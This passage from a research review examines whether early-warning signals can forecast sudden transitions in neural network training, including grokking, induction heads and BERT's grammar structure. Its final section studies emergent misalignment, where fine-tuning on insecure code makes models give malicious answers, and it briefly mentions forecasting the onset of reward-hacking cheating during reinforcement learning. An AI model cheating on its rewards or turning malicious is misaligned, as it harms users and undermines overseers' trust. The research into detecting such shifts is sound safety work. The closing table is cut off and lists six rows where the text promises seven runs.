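The survey also describes a mixed state in which a small group of neurons have learned the right features while the rest remain close to random, much like the first crystal in a supercooled liquid. Detecting this group would warn of a first-order jump even if training did not slow down beforehand. The group should appear as a few unusually large values in the spectrum of a weight matrix, although the warning would last only as long as the group took to spread.

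### A solvable model that doesn't slow down

*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024) solves two simple models of grokking exactly. It treats test error as the order parameter and training time as the control parameter, and classifies the transitions in both models as second-order. By the usual argument, the models should therefore show warning signs before the transition.

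In the simpler model, the inputs are single numbers. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, and the network learns one threshold b between them. Training moves b steadily towards its final value b_∞:

b(t) = b_∞ + (b(0) − b_∞) · exp(−(1 + λ₂)t)

where λ₂ is the strength of weight decay. As long as b is above ε, the test error is ½(1 − exp(ε − b)). Once b reaches ε, the error is exactly zero.

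In one of their examples, ε is 1, b starts at 21 and moves toward 0.7, and there is no weight decay. If the smallest positive training example is at 6, the training error disappears at t = 1.3, when b passes 6, but the test error disappears only at t = 4.2. Between those times, the threshold moves through a region that contains possible test examples but no training examples.

Throughout training, b moves towards its final value at the same relative rate, 1 + λ₂, so it does not slow down as the jump approaches. If each update included weak noise of constant strength, neither the variance nor the autocorrelation of b would rise before the test error reached zero. The transition is abrupt because the test error has a kink at ε, not because any state loses stability. A second-order transition in test error therefore need not be preceded by these warning signs either.

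The models' critical exponents describe how the error falls to zero at the end of the jump. In the simple model, the error just before that point is proportional to the remaining time. In the second model, where the examples fill two balls in D dimensions, it is proportional to the remaining time raised to the power (D + 1)/2. With D = 10, halving the remaining time cuts the error about 45-fold. These exponents give little information about the plateau before the jump, when a warning would be useful.

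Both models also leave out feature learning, because they train only a final linear layer. Typical training sets drawn from them show no long delay, so Žunkovič and Ilievski had to shift the training examples away from where most of the data lie to produce one.

They also trained networks to learn a rule for updating a row of cells. Grokking coincided with spikes in the training loss, and the spikes came with sudden steps in the effective dimensionality of the representations. The spikes could help or harm generalisation, so they seem to mark a change as it happens without showing whether it is an improvement.

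### Glasses and cascades

Another account likens grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass, a material stuck in a disordered arrangement that settles ever more slowly. This would make early warning harder, because a glass usually recovers more slowly the longer it has been left alone, so autocorrelation can rise with age even when no jump is coming. *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, a conference talk, treats a network's weights as the couplings in a magnetic material and finds instead that training quickly destroys the glassy state and replaces it with a hidden order that strengthens as training continues.

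A single run may also contain several transitions. *Cascade of Phase Transitions in the Training of Energy-Based Models* follows the singular values of the weight matrix in restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks that learn to generate data like their training examples. It describes a series of transitions that shape the main patterns the model learns. In such a run, a real sign of instability might precede a minor change instead of the one developers are worried about.

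### Testing the order by changing the size

A steep curve from one network cannot show whether grokking is a true phase transition, because a smooth change can also look steep. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a test from physics, which checks whether the transition becomes sharper in a predictable way as the system grows, as a real one should. They kept the transformer fixed and treated the modulus p as the system's size. Their control parameter was f, the share of the addition table used for training.

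Their order parameter, m, compares the variation of the internal vectors along the five strongest directions with the variation along all the others:

m = ln(share in the top five directions / share in the rest)

For example, m is 0 if the top five directions account for half the variation and 2.2 if they account for 90%. Bi and colleagues measured m on held-out examples late in training, for 13 prime moduli, 10 values of f and 50 seeds per combination, which is 6,500 runs for addition alone.

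To locate the transition, they calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets denote averages over seeds. At a true transition, the curves of U against f should cross at about the same point for every size. They crossed near f = 0.39, with no significant drift as p increased. The variance of m across seeds also peaked near the transition. The peak kept growing with p, as expected for a true transition, and a model in which it levelled off fitted the data much worse. This counts against a merely smooth change, although Bi and colleagues tested only one simple form of levelling off.

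It is still unclear whether the transition is continuous or first-order. In the first set of runs, the minimum of U extrapolated to about zero for very large p, which suggests a continuous transition. A finer set of runs with moduli up to 397 gave −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order one. U becomes negative when a few seeds have a much larger m than the rest. If a tenth of the seeds had m = 3 and the others were close to 0, U would be about −2.3. A first-order transition should also split the seeds into two clear groups, one ordered and one disordered, but Bi and colleagues found only a single group at the two largest moduli.

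This test examines the boundary between training settings. Each network trains at a fixed value of f, and the variance is measured across finished networks rather than across successive steps of one network. Even a definite answer about the order would therefore not show whether a run at f = 0.45 slows down before it groks.

### How training differs from a lake

The theory of critical slowing down assumes that an outside condition changes much more slowly than the system recovers. In Clarke et al.'s (2026) model of connected locations approaching a fold, fluctuations over time gave reliable warning when the locations were strongly connected and the outside condition did not change too quickly. Training time does not automatically meet this requirement, because it only counts updates, and each update changes the network itself.

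The difficulty is greatest in the flat directions along which a network drifts after memorisation. If only weight decay acts on a weight, multiplying it by 0.999 at every step, the recovery time is about 1,000 steps. A reasonable estimate of the variance needs 200 recovery times, which would be 200,000 steps, far longer than Truong and colleagues' transformers took to grok. The network also never settles into a state around which to measure fluctuations.

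The noise in training also depends on the settings. Near the bottom of a bowl with curvature κ, an ordinary gradient update changes a weight w according to

w_new = (1 − ηκ)w − ηξ

where η is the learning rate and ξ is the random part of the gradient. If ξ has variance s², the lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − ηκ and the variance of w is ηs² / (κ(2 − ηκ)). Momentum, a common addition, carries part of the previous update over into the next one. The table starts with η = 0.001, κ = 100 and no momentum, then changes one thing at a time.

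| Change | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1 |
| Curvature falls to a tenth | 0.99 | 9.5 |
| Learning rate falls to a tenth | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Random part of the gradient doubles | 0.90 | 4 |
| Momentum rises from 0 to 0.9 | 0.95 | 9.8 |

Only the fall in curvature is a loss of stability. Requiring variance and autocorrelation to rise together, as Ditlevsen and Johnsen recommend for climate records, would rule out a cut in the learning rate or stronger noise as the cause, but not an increase in momentum, which raises both. Developers know when they change these settings and can reset the baseline. They have less control over the noise, which tends to weaken as a network fits its data and the gradients shrink. This could hide a rise in variance even if the landscape were flattening.

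Unlike past climate changes, training can be repeated. Researchers can train the same network with 50 different seeds, or return to any checkpoint and change one setting. They can also compare many networks at the same step instead of waiting for one network to fluctuate. Clarke et al. found that differences between weakly connected locations gave reliable warning even when the outside condition changed quickly. Separately trained networks are not connected, so variation between them might serve the same purpose. However, this variation will also rise as soon as the first few networks grok, so a fair test would have to exclude those networks.

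### Disturbing a network on purpose

The most direct way to measure a system's stability is to disturb it and watch what happens. Wang and colleagues did this with transformers that grokked on modular addition. They added random noise in windows where their alarm signal was high (four runs) or low (five runs), then measured how far training deviated over a short period.

| Strength of noise | High-signal windows | Low-signal windows | Ratio |
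|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.029 | 3.1 |

The networks were therefore about three times as sensitive when the signal was high. One run disturbed in a high-signal window never recovered, but neither did one disturbed in a low-signal window early in training.

This is not yet evidence of critical slowing down. Near a stable state, halving a small disturbance should halve the deviation, but here the weaker noise produced slightly larger deviations in both kinds of window. Most of the measured deviation may therefore reflect how fast any two slightly different copies of a network drift apart. A network's outputs also change quickly around a jump, so a disturbance that only delayed training by a few steps would cause a large deviation then. All the disturbed runs were ones that grok, so the experiment does not show whether networks that never grok become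 equally sensitive.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the weight norm could explain the result. When they sorted the disturbed runs by norm instead, the deviation in high-norm windows was 0.41 times that in low-norm windows, so a larger norm did not mean greater sensitivity. But the check can't show what caused the sensitivity, because the norm tended to be low when the signal was high, so the two ways of sorting picked out neighbouring periods of training.

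Knowing when a network was sensitive did not help to control it either. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever the alarm went off. Grokking came no sooner than under fixed or random schedules, and a tenth of the runs failed, compared with none under those schedules.

A stricter test would measure recovery time. Researchers could copy a checkpoint, disturb one copy slightly, train both and track the distance between them. Because both copies would drift and could be trained on identical batches, comparing them would remove much of the trend and noise that complicate a single record. If the distance halved in 100 steps early in the plateau and in 400 steps later, the restoring rate would have fallen to a quarter of its earlier value. The same measurements in networks that never grok would show whether the slowing was specific to grokking.

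The direction of the disturbance matters as much as its size. In a network with 290,000 weights, like Xu's, a random disturbance puts on average 1/290,000 of its squared length along any one direction. If the network is losing stability along a single direction, a random disturbance will barely move it that way, and the copies may appear to recover as quickly as ever.

Methods that follow many variables at once could help find that direction. *Early warnings of critical transitions* (2026) argues that modelling how several variables predict one another can reveal more than measuring each variable's autocorrelation separately, especially when a system has more than one time scale. In related climate research, *Devicing early-warning signals using linear response* (Santos Gutierrez, 2026) estimated how quickly different patterns of disturbance die out in an ocean model, and found that the slowest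 recovery slowed further before a transition.

Wang and colleagues' alarm already computes the quantities needed for such a measurement in neural networks. It fits a linear rule to recent changes in the network's confidence, and the rule's eigenvalues indicate how quickly different patterns fade. An eigenvalue of 0.99, for example, means that a pattern loses 1% of its strength at each step. However, the fit is rough. At the weight decay used for the disturbance experiment, its prediction error was 28%, compared with 38% for assuming that nothing would change. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on the eigenvalues when the rule fits badly, which tends to happen around a jump.

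## Testing the signals as forecasts

Wang and colleagues raise an alarm when their linear rule fits poorly, as it does around a jump. They are among the few researchers to report false alarms alongside lead times. At their chosen threshold, only four in ten alarms were correct. Researchers have tested most other signals less strictly, and no signal has yet passed every check required of a dependable forecast.

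### When a simple rule stops fitting

Wang and colleagues use 100 training examples as their probe set. Every two steps, they record the log probability the network gives each correct answer. They reduce the 100 values to 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. The percentiles keep information that an average would lose. An average of −1 could mean that every example is at −1, or that 90 are at 0 and ten are at −10.

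Next, they join several successive sets of percentiles into one long vector, ξ, so that it reflects recent changes as well as current values. For each window of 500 steps, they look for a matrix A such that multiplying any ξ by A gives approximately the next one. They keep the ten leading patterns of change in A, start from the first vector in the window and apply the rule repeatedly to reconstruct the rest. If ξ̂ is the reconstruction, the residual is

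residual = √(Σ‖ξ − ξ̂‖²) / √(Σ‖ξ‖²)

It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 when the errors are as large as the data.

Applied to a single number instead of a vector, the rule can only multiply by a constant. The sequence −8, −4, −2, −1 halves each time, so the rule reproduces it exactly and the residual is 0. For the sequence −4, −4, −4, −1, the best constant is 0.75, which gives −4, −3, −2.25, −1.69 and a residual of about 0.30. The residual therefore stays low during steady improvement and rises when the pace changes, as it also would after a sudden deterioration.

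The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. It has to detect the early part of the rise because the residual usually peaks too late to serve as a warning. In runs with a weight decay of 1, the peak came at about step 4,370 on average, roughly 1,000 steps after the grokking step.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on other measurements, using four runs that grokked. With log-probabilities, the alarm went off in all four runs, but before grokking in only two. With the network's raw output scores, it went off in three runs, each time after grokking. With the network's hidden activity, it never went off. They caution that this last result doesn't show hidden activity contains less information. Their method suits measurements that give one number per example, and they kept the same settings for hidden activity, which has about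 1,900 dimensions.

### Two scores for one detector

Detectors are often evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with a jump gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Wang and colleagues report 0.93 for their 17 test runs, of which five grokked and twelve did not. This means that the signal correctly ordered 56 of the 60 pairs of one run that grokked and one that did not. The 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 1.

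The alarm itself did much worse. It caught four of the five jumps but also went off in six of the twelve other runs. The 95% intervals are 28–99% for the detection rate and 21–79% for the false-alarm rate. If the ten alarms had been assigned to the 17 runs at random, there would be a 28% chance that at least four of the five grokking runs got one, so the results are weak evidence that the alarm does better than chance.

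The median lead time of 1,068 steps is also uncertain, with an interval from 142 to 2,426. The median excludes the grokking run in which the alarm came too late, and including that run lowers it to 574 steps.

The AUROC of 0.93 seems inconsistent with these results. A stricter version of the alarm caught two of the five jumps and went off in a quarter of the other runs, and a detector with that record can have an AUROC of at most 0.85. The discrepancy probably arises because an alarm counts as a success only if it comes before the jump, whereas a high residual during or after the jump can also raise the AUROC. If so, the AUROC shows that the residual distinguishes runs with a jump from runs without one, but not that it does so in advance.

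The score also depends on how researchers reduce each training run to one number. When Wang and colleagues used the highest residual in each of 22 runs, the AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing. The peak residual averaged 0.78 in runs without weight decay, which did not grok in time, and 0.63 in runs with a weight decay of 1, which did.

Finally, Wang and colleagues applied the same alarm rule to another set of seeds, with five runs that grokked and eleven that did not. The alarm did not go off in any run. They conclude that the rule is sensitive to the choice of seeds and do not claim to have calibrated it.

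### How many alarms would be right

The share of alarms that are right, called the precision, depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate b:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Sudden behavioural change occurred in 5 of the 17 test runs (29%). The signal gave a warning in 4 of those 5 runs (80%) and a false alarm in 6 of the other 12 (50%), so 40% of its warnings were correct. Choosing runs at random would have been right 29% of the time.

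If only 1% of runs contained a jump, 1,000 runs would produce eight correct alarms and 495 false ones, a precision of 1.6%. Pooling both sets of seeds lowers the detection rate to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 26%, but precision at a 1% base rate barely changes, at 1.5%.

At that base rate, even a detector that caught every jump would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% for half of its alarms to be right. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 300 runs without a jump, none of which sets off an alarm. With fewer runs, a detector whose true rate was above 1% could have more than a 5% chance of producing no false alarms by luck. No published test of these signals comes close to 300 such runs.

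### Which runs count as negatives

The twelve runs that did not grok appear to be those with weaker weight decay, since the test included four seeds at each of three weaker settings. These runs might have grokked later. Wang and colleagues stopped training at step 6,000, but they report that networks without weight decay generalise slowly, some only after 500,000 steps. Howe calls such runs "budget-censored" and notes that an alarm during one can be legitimate.

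Second, the weight decay setting alone might have separated the two groups before training began. This would explain the weight norm's AUROC of 0.98 on the 22 runs. Weight decay acts directly on the norm, so the norm may mainly have reflected which setting each run used. But when Wang and colleagues chose thresholds intended to give each signal a false-alarm rate of 50%, the norm gave no alarms on the test seeds. The residual gave timely warning of three jumps out of four, though by a median of only 274 steps. A fairer test would compare runs that have identical settings but differ in whether they grok.

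Howe avoids the first problem by instead using training runs in which the skill of continuing repeated sequences cannot form. Howe's warning signal is the formation of a component that attends to the previous word, and it did not appear in any of ten small language models trained on text without repetition.

Howe then designed a harder test, using a language in which looking at the previous word was useful for other reasons. The component now formed in all ten models that could not learn the skill, so the false-alarm rate was 100%. The false alarms disappeared in both languages when a warning required a slight early improvement in the skill as well as the component. But 20 runs without a false alarm are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

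In Howe's experiments with arithmetic tasks, no method kept false alarms to 5%. Some networks formed the right internal structure but still could not generalise. They showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jumps, so any threshold low enough to detect the successful networks also produced false alarms for these.

### Memorisation gives earlier notice

A long lead time is easy to achieve because, as Sivasankar points out, anything that changes while a network fits its training data will precede grokking. Sivasankar checked 179 runs that grokked, across multiplication with three moduli and six mathematical groups, and in every run the network memorised its training set before it grokked. On average, memorisation also came earlier than any version of Sivasankar's circuit measure, which tracks how many neurons share the same pattern.

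In the transformers that Truong and colleagues trained, an alarm triggered by perfect training accuracy would have given almost 14,000 steps' notice of grokking on average, compared with 1,020 for the drop in spectral entropy. But that alarm would have been useless, because every network that memorises would trigger it, whether or not the network later groks.

A signal therefore has to predict something that memorisation does not, such as which run will grok sooner. Sivasankar's circuit measure barely does this. Within a task, the step at which the measure crossed its threshold had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the grokking step.

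Using the measure to forecast the grokking step would usually be less accurate than predicting the average grokking step for every run. One such forecast adds the usual delay to the step at which the measure crosses its threshold. For multiplication modulo 97, this forecast would typically be wrong by about 1,110 steps, compared with about 550 for the average. The average did better in eight of the nine tasks. A formula that gave the measure less weight would avoid most of the extra error, but the correlation is too weak for it to improve much on the average.

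Sivasankar has withdrawn two claims made in an earlier version of the paper: that the measure is a cause of grokking, and that it is the earliest available predictor of the circuit's formation. The evidence for the first claim was an experiment that changed weight decay without manipulating the measure itself. The original significance test was also faulty, because shuffling the labels barely changed the result and so provided no real comparison. These errors also affect Truong's audit of effective rank, which cites the earlier version's average lead time of about 1,700 steps and describes the measure as "permutation-tested".

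Held-out data provide another simple baseline. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, an alarm set at 34% test accuracy would have given about 1,900 steps' notice. That is longer than the typical lead time of either the residual or the entropy drop, although those were measured in other networks. Researchers should report how far a signal precedes the first clear improvement in test accuracy or loss, as well as how far it precedes near-perfect accuracy.

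Howe's component passes this kind of test, since it gave far more notice than a threshold on the training loss.

### Choosing a threshold honestly

A threshold chosen after seeing the results will seem to predict better than it does, as with Truong and colleagues' critical entropy. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a measure of internal representations that distinguished two kinds of disturbance to an image model long before the loss did. The paper warns that its thresholds were chosen afterwards and that each condition had only one seed, so the lead times can't yet be treated as detection times.

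Howe tested a signal based on the spectrum of a network's internal vectors, which requires no labels. It gave 34,200 steps' notice in an initial test. Howe then wrote down the rule and the criterion for failure before training new networks. The signal raised false alarms in networks that could not generalise, and further analysis showed that it had largely been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure.

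Measuring untrained networks helps check whether an alarm threshold is high enough. Sivasankar measured 200 of them for each task. On the task of combining permutations of five objects, untrained networks scored 0.20 on average and 95% scored below 0.40, while 95% of random profiles scored below 0.08. An alarm set just above the level of random noise would therefore have gone off in many networks before training began.

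The threshold also has to work without information from later steps. Sivasankar's stricter rule counts a crossing only if the measure stays above the threshold for 500 steps, but dates it to the start of that period. Someone monitoring a live run could confirm the crossing only after the 500 steps had passed. For multiplication modulo 113, where the average lead time is 405 steps, the alarm would come about 95 steps after grokking on average.

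### New runs, new tasks and new recipes

An alarm must at least predict runs that were not used to design it. Truong and colleagues met this requirement, but again only for forecasts made one step before grokking. They predicted each run from the other nine, with an average error of 3.2%.

Howe ran a more demanding test, fixing a forecast rule on one group of language models and then applying it to 20 new ones. Ten had a wider design and sparser repetition, and ten were trained on a different artificial language. The forecast was a 300-step range, and 19 of the 20 models acquired the skill within it. In the original 30 models, by comparison, the skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

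A signal can also fail on a new task or network. Wang and colleagues' alarm gave less notice on modular multiplication than on addition, and failed in some settings, including one where half the table was used for training. In a smaller transformer, the residual peaked at only 0.24 on average, which leaves less room for a tenfold rise. Truong found a perfect negative rank correlation (−1.0) between the weight norm allowed in plain networks and their final effective rank, but in transformers the correlation was only 0.14.

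*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) reports a similar problem with loss explosions, in which training breaks down and the loss rises sharply. Weight norms and measures of rank were poor warnings because a value that preceded failure in one network could be normal in another, so an alarm based on them needs a stable run for comparison.

Forecasting is harder still when the training recipe changes. Howe combined several measurements into a forecaster for grokking in image classifiers. On new seeds with the usual recipe, it gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice, about 60% of the delay before grokking, and raised no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. When Howe changed the recipe to control the weight norm, the forecaster no longer gave useful warnings.

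The new recipe disrupted the same measurements that had prevented false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network's internal vectors encoded still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps' notice, but it was prone to false alarms on other tasks. Howe improved on this trade-off by combining the probe with a range of weight norms that earlier experiments had shown to permit generalisation. The combination gave 12,400 steps' notice under the new recipe, but it required knowing in advance how the norm affects grokking in these networks.

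### Changing only the signal

To test whether a signal causes a sudden change in behaviour, researchers have to change the signal without changing anything else that affects training. Truong and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has done this for any proposed explanation of grokking, including their own.

A partial solution is to change a measurement without changing the network's outputs. Suppose a network's internal vectors vary equally in two directions. Stretching one direction threefold changes their shares of the variation from 50% each to 10% and 90%, which lowers the entropy sharply. If the next layer divides that direction by three, every output stays the same, which would show that low entropy is not enough for generalisation. Further training would show whether lower entropy makes grokking happen sooner, although the stretch would also change the gradients and the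 effect of weight decay. Comparing different stretches that give the same entropy could help separate these effects.

### How the main signals compare

The table applies these tests to the main signals. A dash means that there is no reported result.

| Signal | Silent in runs without a jump | Threshold fixed in advance | Better than simple baselines | Checked on untrained networks | Works on new runs or tasks | Changed on its own |
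|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Unclear | Only for a known recipe | Not shown | – | Fails under a new recipe | Partly; also alters effective learning rate |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | No | Not for the critical level | Beats the norm; not compared with a step counter | – | Timely in 5 of 10 permutation runs | No |
| Class-separation ratio (Golwala) | Not tested | Yes | Not compared with held-out loss | – | Early on most tasks | No |
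| Circuit measure (Sivasankar) | Not tested | Yes | No; memorisation is earlier | Yes | Depends on the task | No |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | No | Yes | Barely beats an alarm at a fixed step | – | Early on three kinds of task | No; related pushes had mixed effects |
| Log-probability residual (Wang and colleagues) | No; 6 false alarms in 12 runs | Yes | Mixed | – | No alarms on a second set of seeds | – |
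| Spectral heat capacity | No false-alarm rate reported | Same method throughout | – | – | Early in four settings | – |
| Precursor component (Howe) | Depends on the language | Yes | Yes | – | 19 of 20 forecasts correct | – |

Howe's precursor has the strongest record, but it works only when researchers already know the precursor of the skill they want to forecast. The signals that don't require this knowledge either gave false alarms or haven't been tested on enough runs in which no sudden change occurs.

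## Evidence from language models

In a few language models, an internal change came before a sudden change in behaviour, but researchers almost always worked out the order after training had finished. Reports conflict on whether the internal change comes first in emergent misalignment, the clearest safety-relevant case. The best forecast of a harmful change was for the onset of cheating during reinforcement learning, and it used no internal measurements.

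### Sudden progress or coarse scoring

An ability can seem to arrive suddenly because of how researchers score it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in 2023 about abilities that appeared abruptly as language models grew larger (recounted in Hong and Hong, 2025, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*). If a task needs ten correct tokens in a row (a token is a word or part of a word) and a model gets each one right with probability p, the share of fully correct answers rises only from 0.1% to 11% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It then reaches 90% when p is 0.99.

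The original argument was about finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive steps of one training run. When a jump arises this way, the log probability of the correct answer rises long before accuracy does, so developers can get a warning without looking inside the network.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They found abrupt changes that remained when they used continuous measures instead of accuracy, and when they plotted progress against the weight norm instead of the training step.

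Hong and Hong looked for a jump in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, which learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The length of its words, the number of correct words and the variety of its vocabulary all changed abruptly at about the same point in training, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong interpret this as evidence of a real reorganisation. But a word is correct only if every letter is right, so the count of correct words has the same weakness as the ten-token task. All three measures also come from the same generated text, so they would tend to change together even without a reorganisation.

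Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, applied a stricter test to a model with 160 million parameters. They added up the correlations between distant words in the model's text and checked whether the total grew with the length of the text. The total barely grew with length during roughly the first 100 training steps, but it did at step 128. They also observed critical slowing down in the generated text as they varied the randomness of the model's word choices, but this does not show that training slows down before a jump.

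### Induction heads form as the skill appears

Transformers pass information between tokens through components called attention heads, each of which selects the earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a story, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

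Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked induction heads in 34 transformers. They also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next, by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. After a short period between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it was lower by about 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct token was about 50% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th.

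Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in language models during the same period as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, so the heads gave no lead time. The change also showed up as a bump in the training loss, so a monitor could have detected it without looking inside the model. For the large models, the researchers had only 15 snapshots of training, which they acknowledge makes the coincidence weaker evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. With so few snapshots, a short lead could also have gone unnoticed.

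The evidence that induction heads help cause in-context learning is much stronger. An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation. Standard one-layer transformers therefore can't form induction heads, and they developed little in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that induction heads could form in a single layer, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

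*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in a small transformer trained to copy the right label from examples in its input. The model first learned to choose at random between the two labels it had just seen. Its loss then dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

Howe got early warning in small language models by tracking only the first half of this mechanism, the component that attends to the previous word. One part of a circuit may therefore appear before the behaviour changes, even if the finished circuit appears only as the change happens.

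### Grammar inside the network before grammar in its answers

In the BERT experiments, some attention heads began to specialise in grammatical links, such as the link between an adjective and its noun, before the model's grammatical ability improved. Chen and colleagues measured this specialisation by comparing the heads' connections with the grammatical links marked in 1,000 newspaper documents. They tested grammatical ability by giving the model pairs of sentences and checking whether it preferred the grammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

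In all three runs, the attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the training loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The grammar score began to rise sharply later in the same fall, so the lead time was shorter than the fall. Because the loss started dropping when the attention structure appeared, the loss curve would have given similar warning.

Chen and colleagues dated both changes in hindsight. For each measurement f, they looked for the sharpest upward bend in the curve, which is the step t that maximises

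[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Suppose the grammar score at five evenly spaced checkpoints is 55, 56, 57, 63 and 68. The bend is at the third checkpoint, where the gain per interval rises from 1 to 6. Someone watching the run live could see the bend only at the fourth checkpoint, and couldn't rule out a sharper one later.

In the study's most useful experiment, Chen and colleagues intervened on the signal itself by adding a term to the loss that penalised attention to grammatically linked words. With this penalty, neither the attention structure nor the grammar score showed a clear jump. After 100,000 steps, the grammar score was 67%, compared with 74% in ordinary runs. They conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The experiment is more direct evidence than Truong and colleagues have for spectral entropy, though the penalised model still kept about 70% of the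 ordinary model's advantage over guessing.

Increasing the structure by rewarding the same kind of attention did not improve grammar either. The grammar score stayed at 74%, and the model became worse at filling in hidden words. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the amount of structure did not correlate with ability. The signal may therefore indicate that an ability is about to appear, but not which run will be better at it.

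Chen and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of BERT's internal vectors. It fell steeply just before the attention structure appeared, then rose until the grammar score began to increase sharply. The rise is the more distinctive signal, because intrinsic dimension was falling during most of training. But researchers studying grokking usually look for a fall.

### Representation geometry during pretraining

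Larger language models show a similar mixture of expansion and compression. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined two families of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured effective rank during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They calculated it from the vectors for the last token in each of about 10,000 passages.

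Effective rank collapsed at the very beginning of training, then grew two- to threefold, then declined. As it grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in their training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly at about the time this match stopped improving, and most of the gain came while effective rank was declining.

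The decline in effective rank poorly predicts any particular skill. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions improved during both the expansion and the decline. The largest model in one family, with 7 billion parameters, also showed signs of further expansion and compression later in pretraining. In a simplified model, Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases with ordinary cross-entropy training, as long as some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer internal dimensions than tokens to choose from. Nearly every language model meets these conditions, so a fall in effective rank does not necessarily mean that a new ability is coming.

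Li and colleagues also tested which directions the models needed for the science questions. Keeping only the ten strongest directions reduced a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 23%, while removing those ten left accuracy at 85%. The directions that contribute most to a fall in effective rank may therefore contribute little to the ability that appears at the same time. They describe their results as mainly correlational and do not use them to make a forecast.

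### Routes through a model with many experts

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. An input's route is the sequence of experts it mainly uses.

The study compared routes by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one route into another. For example, the routes 3-1-5 and 3-2-5 have an edit distance of 1. Early in training, most inputs took similar routes. The routes diverged as the model memorised its training text, then became more alike again. Benchmark accuracy typically rose only after the model had memorised enough text on the same subject, and this delay was longer for harder material.

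The later convergence of routes tracked accuracy closely, with correlations between edit distance and accuracy of −0.93 to −0.98 across four subjects. A second measure, of how smoothly each route passed from layer to layer, correlated with accuracy about as strongly. Both measures can be computed from training text alone, whereas measuring accuracy involved fine-tuning every checkpoint to follow instructions.

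But these correlations contain little information about timing. Li, Fan and Zhou used ten evenly spaced checkpoints, roughly 120,000 steps apart, and included only those after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. The rank correlations they report imply that four to six checkpoints were left for each subject. Any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly over so few points, so the number of training steps would also correlate strongly with accuracy. For chemistry, the training loss had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.95, as strong as that of either routing measure, even though loss normally falls as accuracy rises.

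The definition of memorisation also depends on later checkpoints, because an example counts as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stays low and close to its final value. The results therefore suggest that routing can help track generalisation once it has started, but not that it can predict when generalisation will start.

### When harmful answers appear in emergent misalignment

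Researchers can reproduce emergent misalignment, a harmful change in behaviour, within a short fine-tuning run. In the original example, fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. To find when this change happens, researchers usually have another language model grade many answers, often against a fixed cut-off, so the scoring can make the change look more sudden than it is.

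In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model twice on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both runs, and three others did so in one run. The table shows how far each of these seven runs had progressed at the last checkpoint before the difference became significant.

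| Model | Last checkpoint before misalignment | Share of insecure-coding skill already learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | Step 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | Step 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | Step 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | Step 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Step 36 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Step 28 | 87% |
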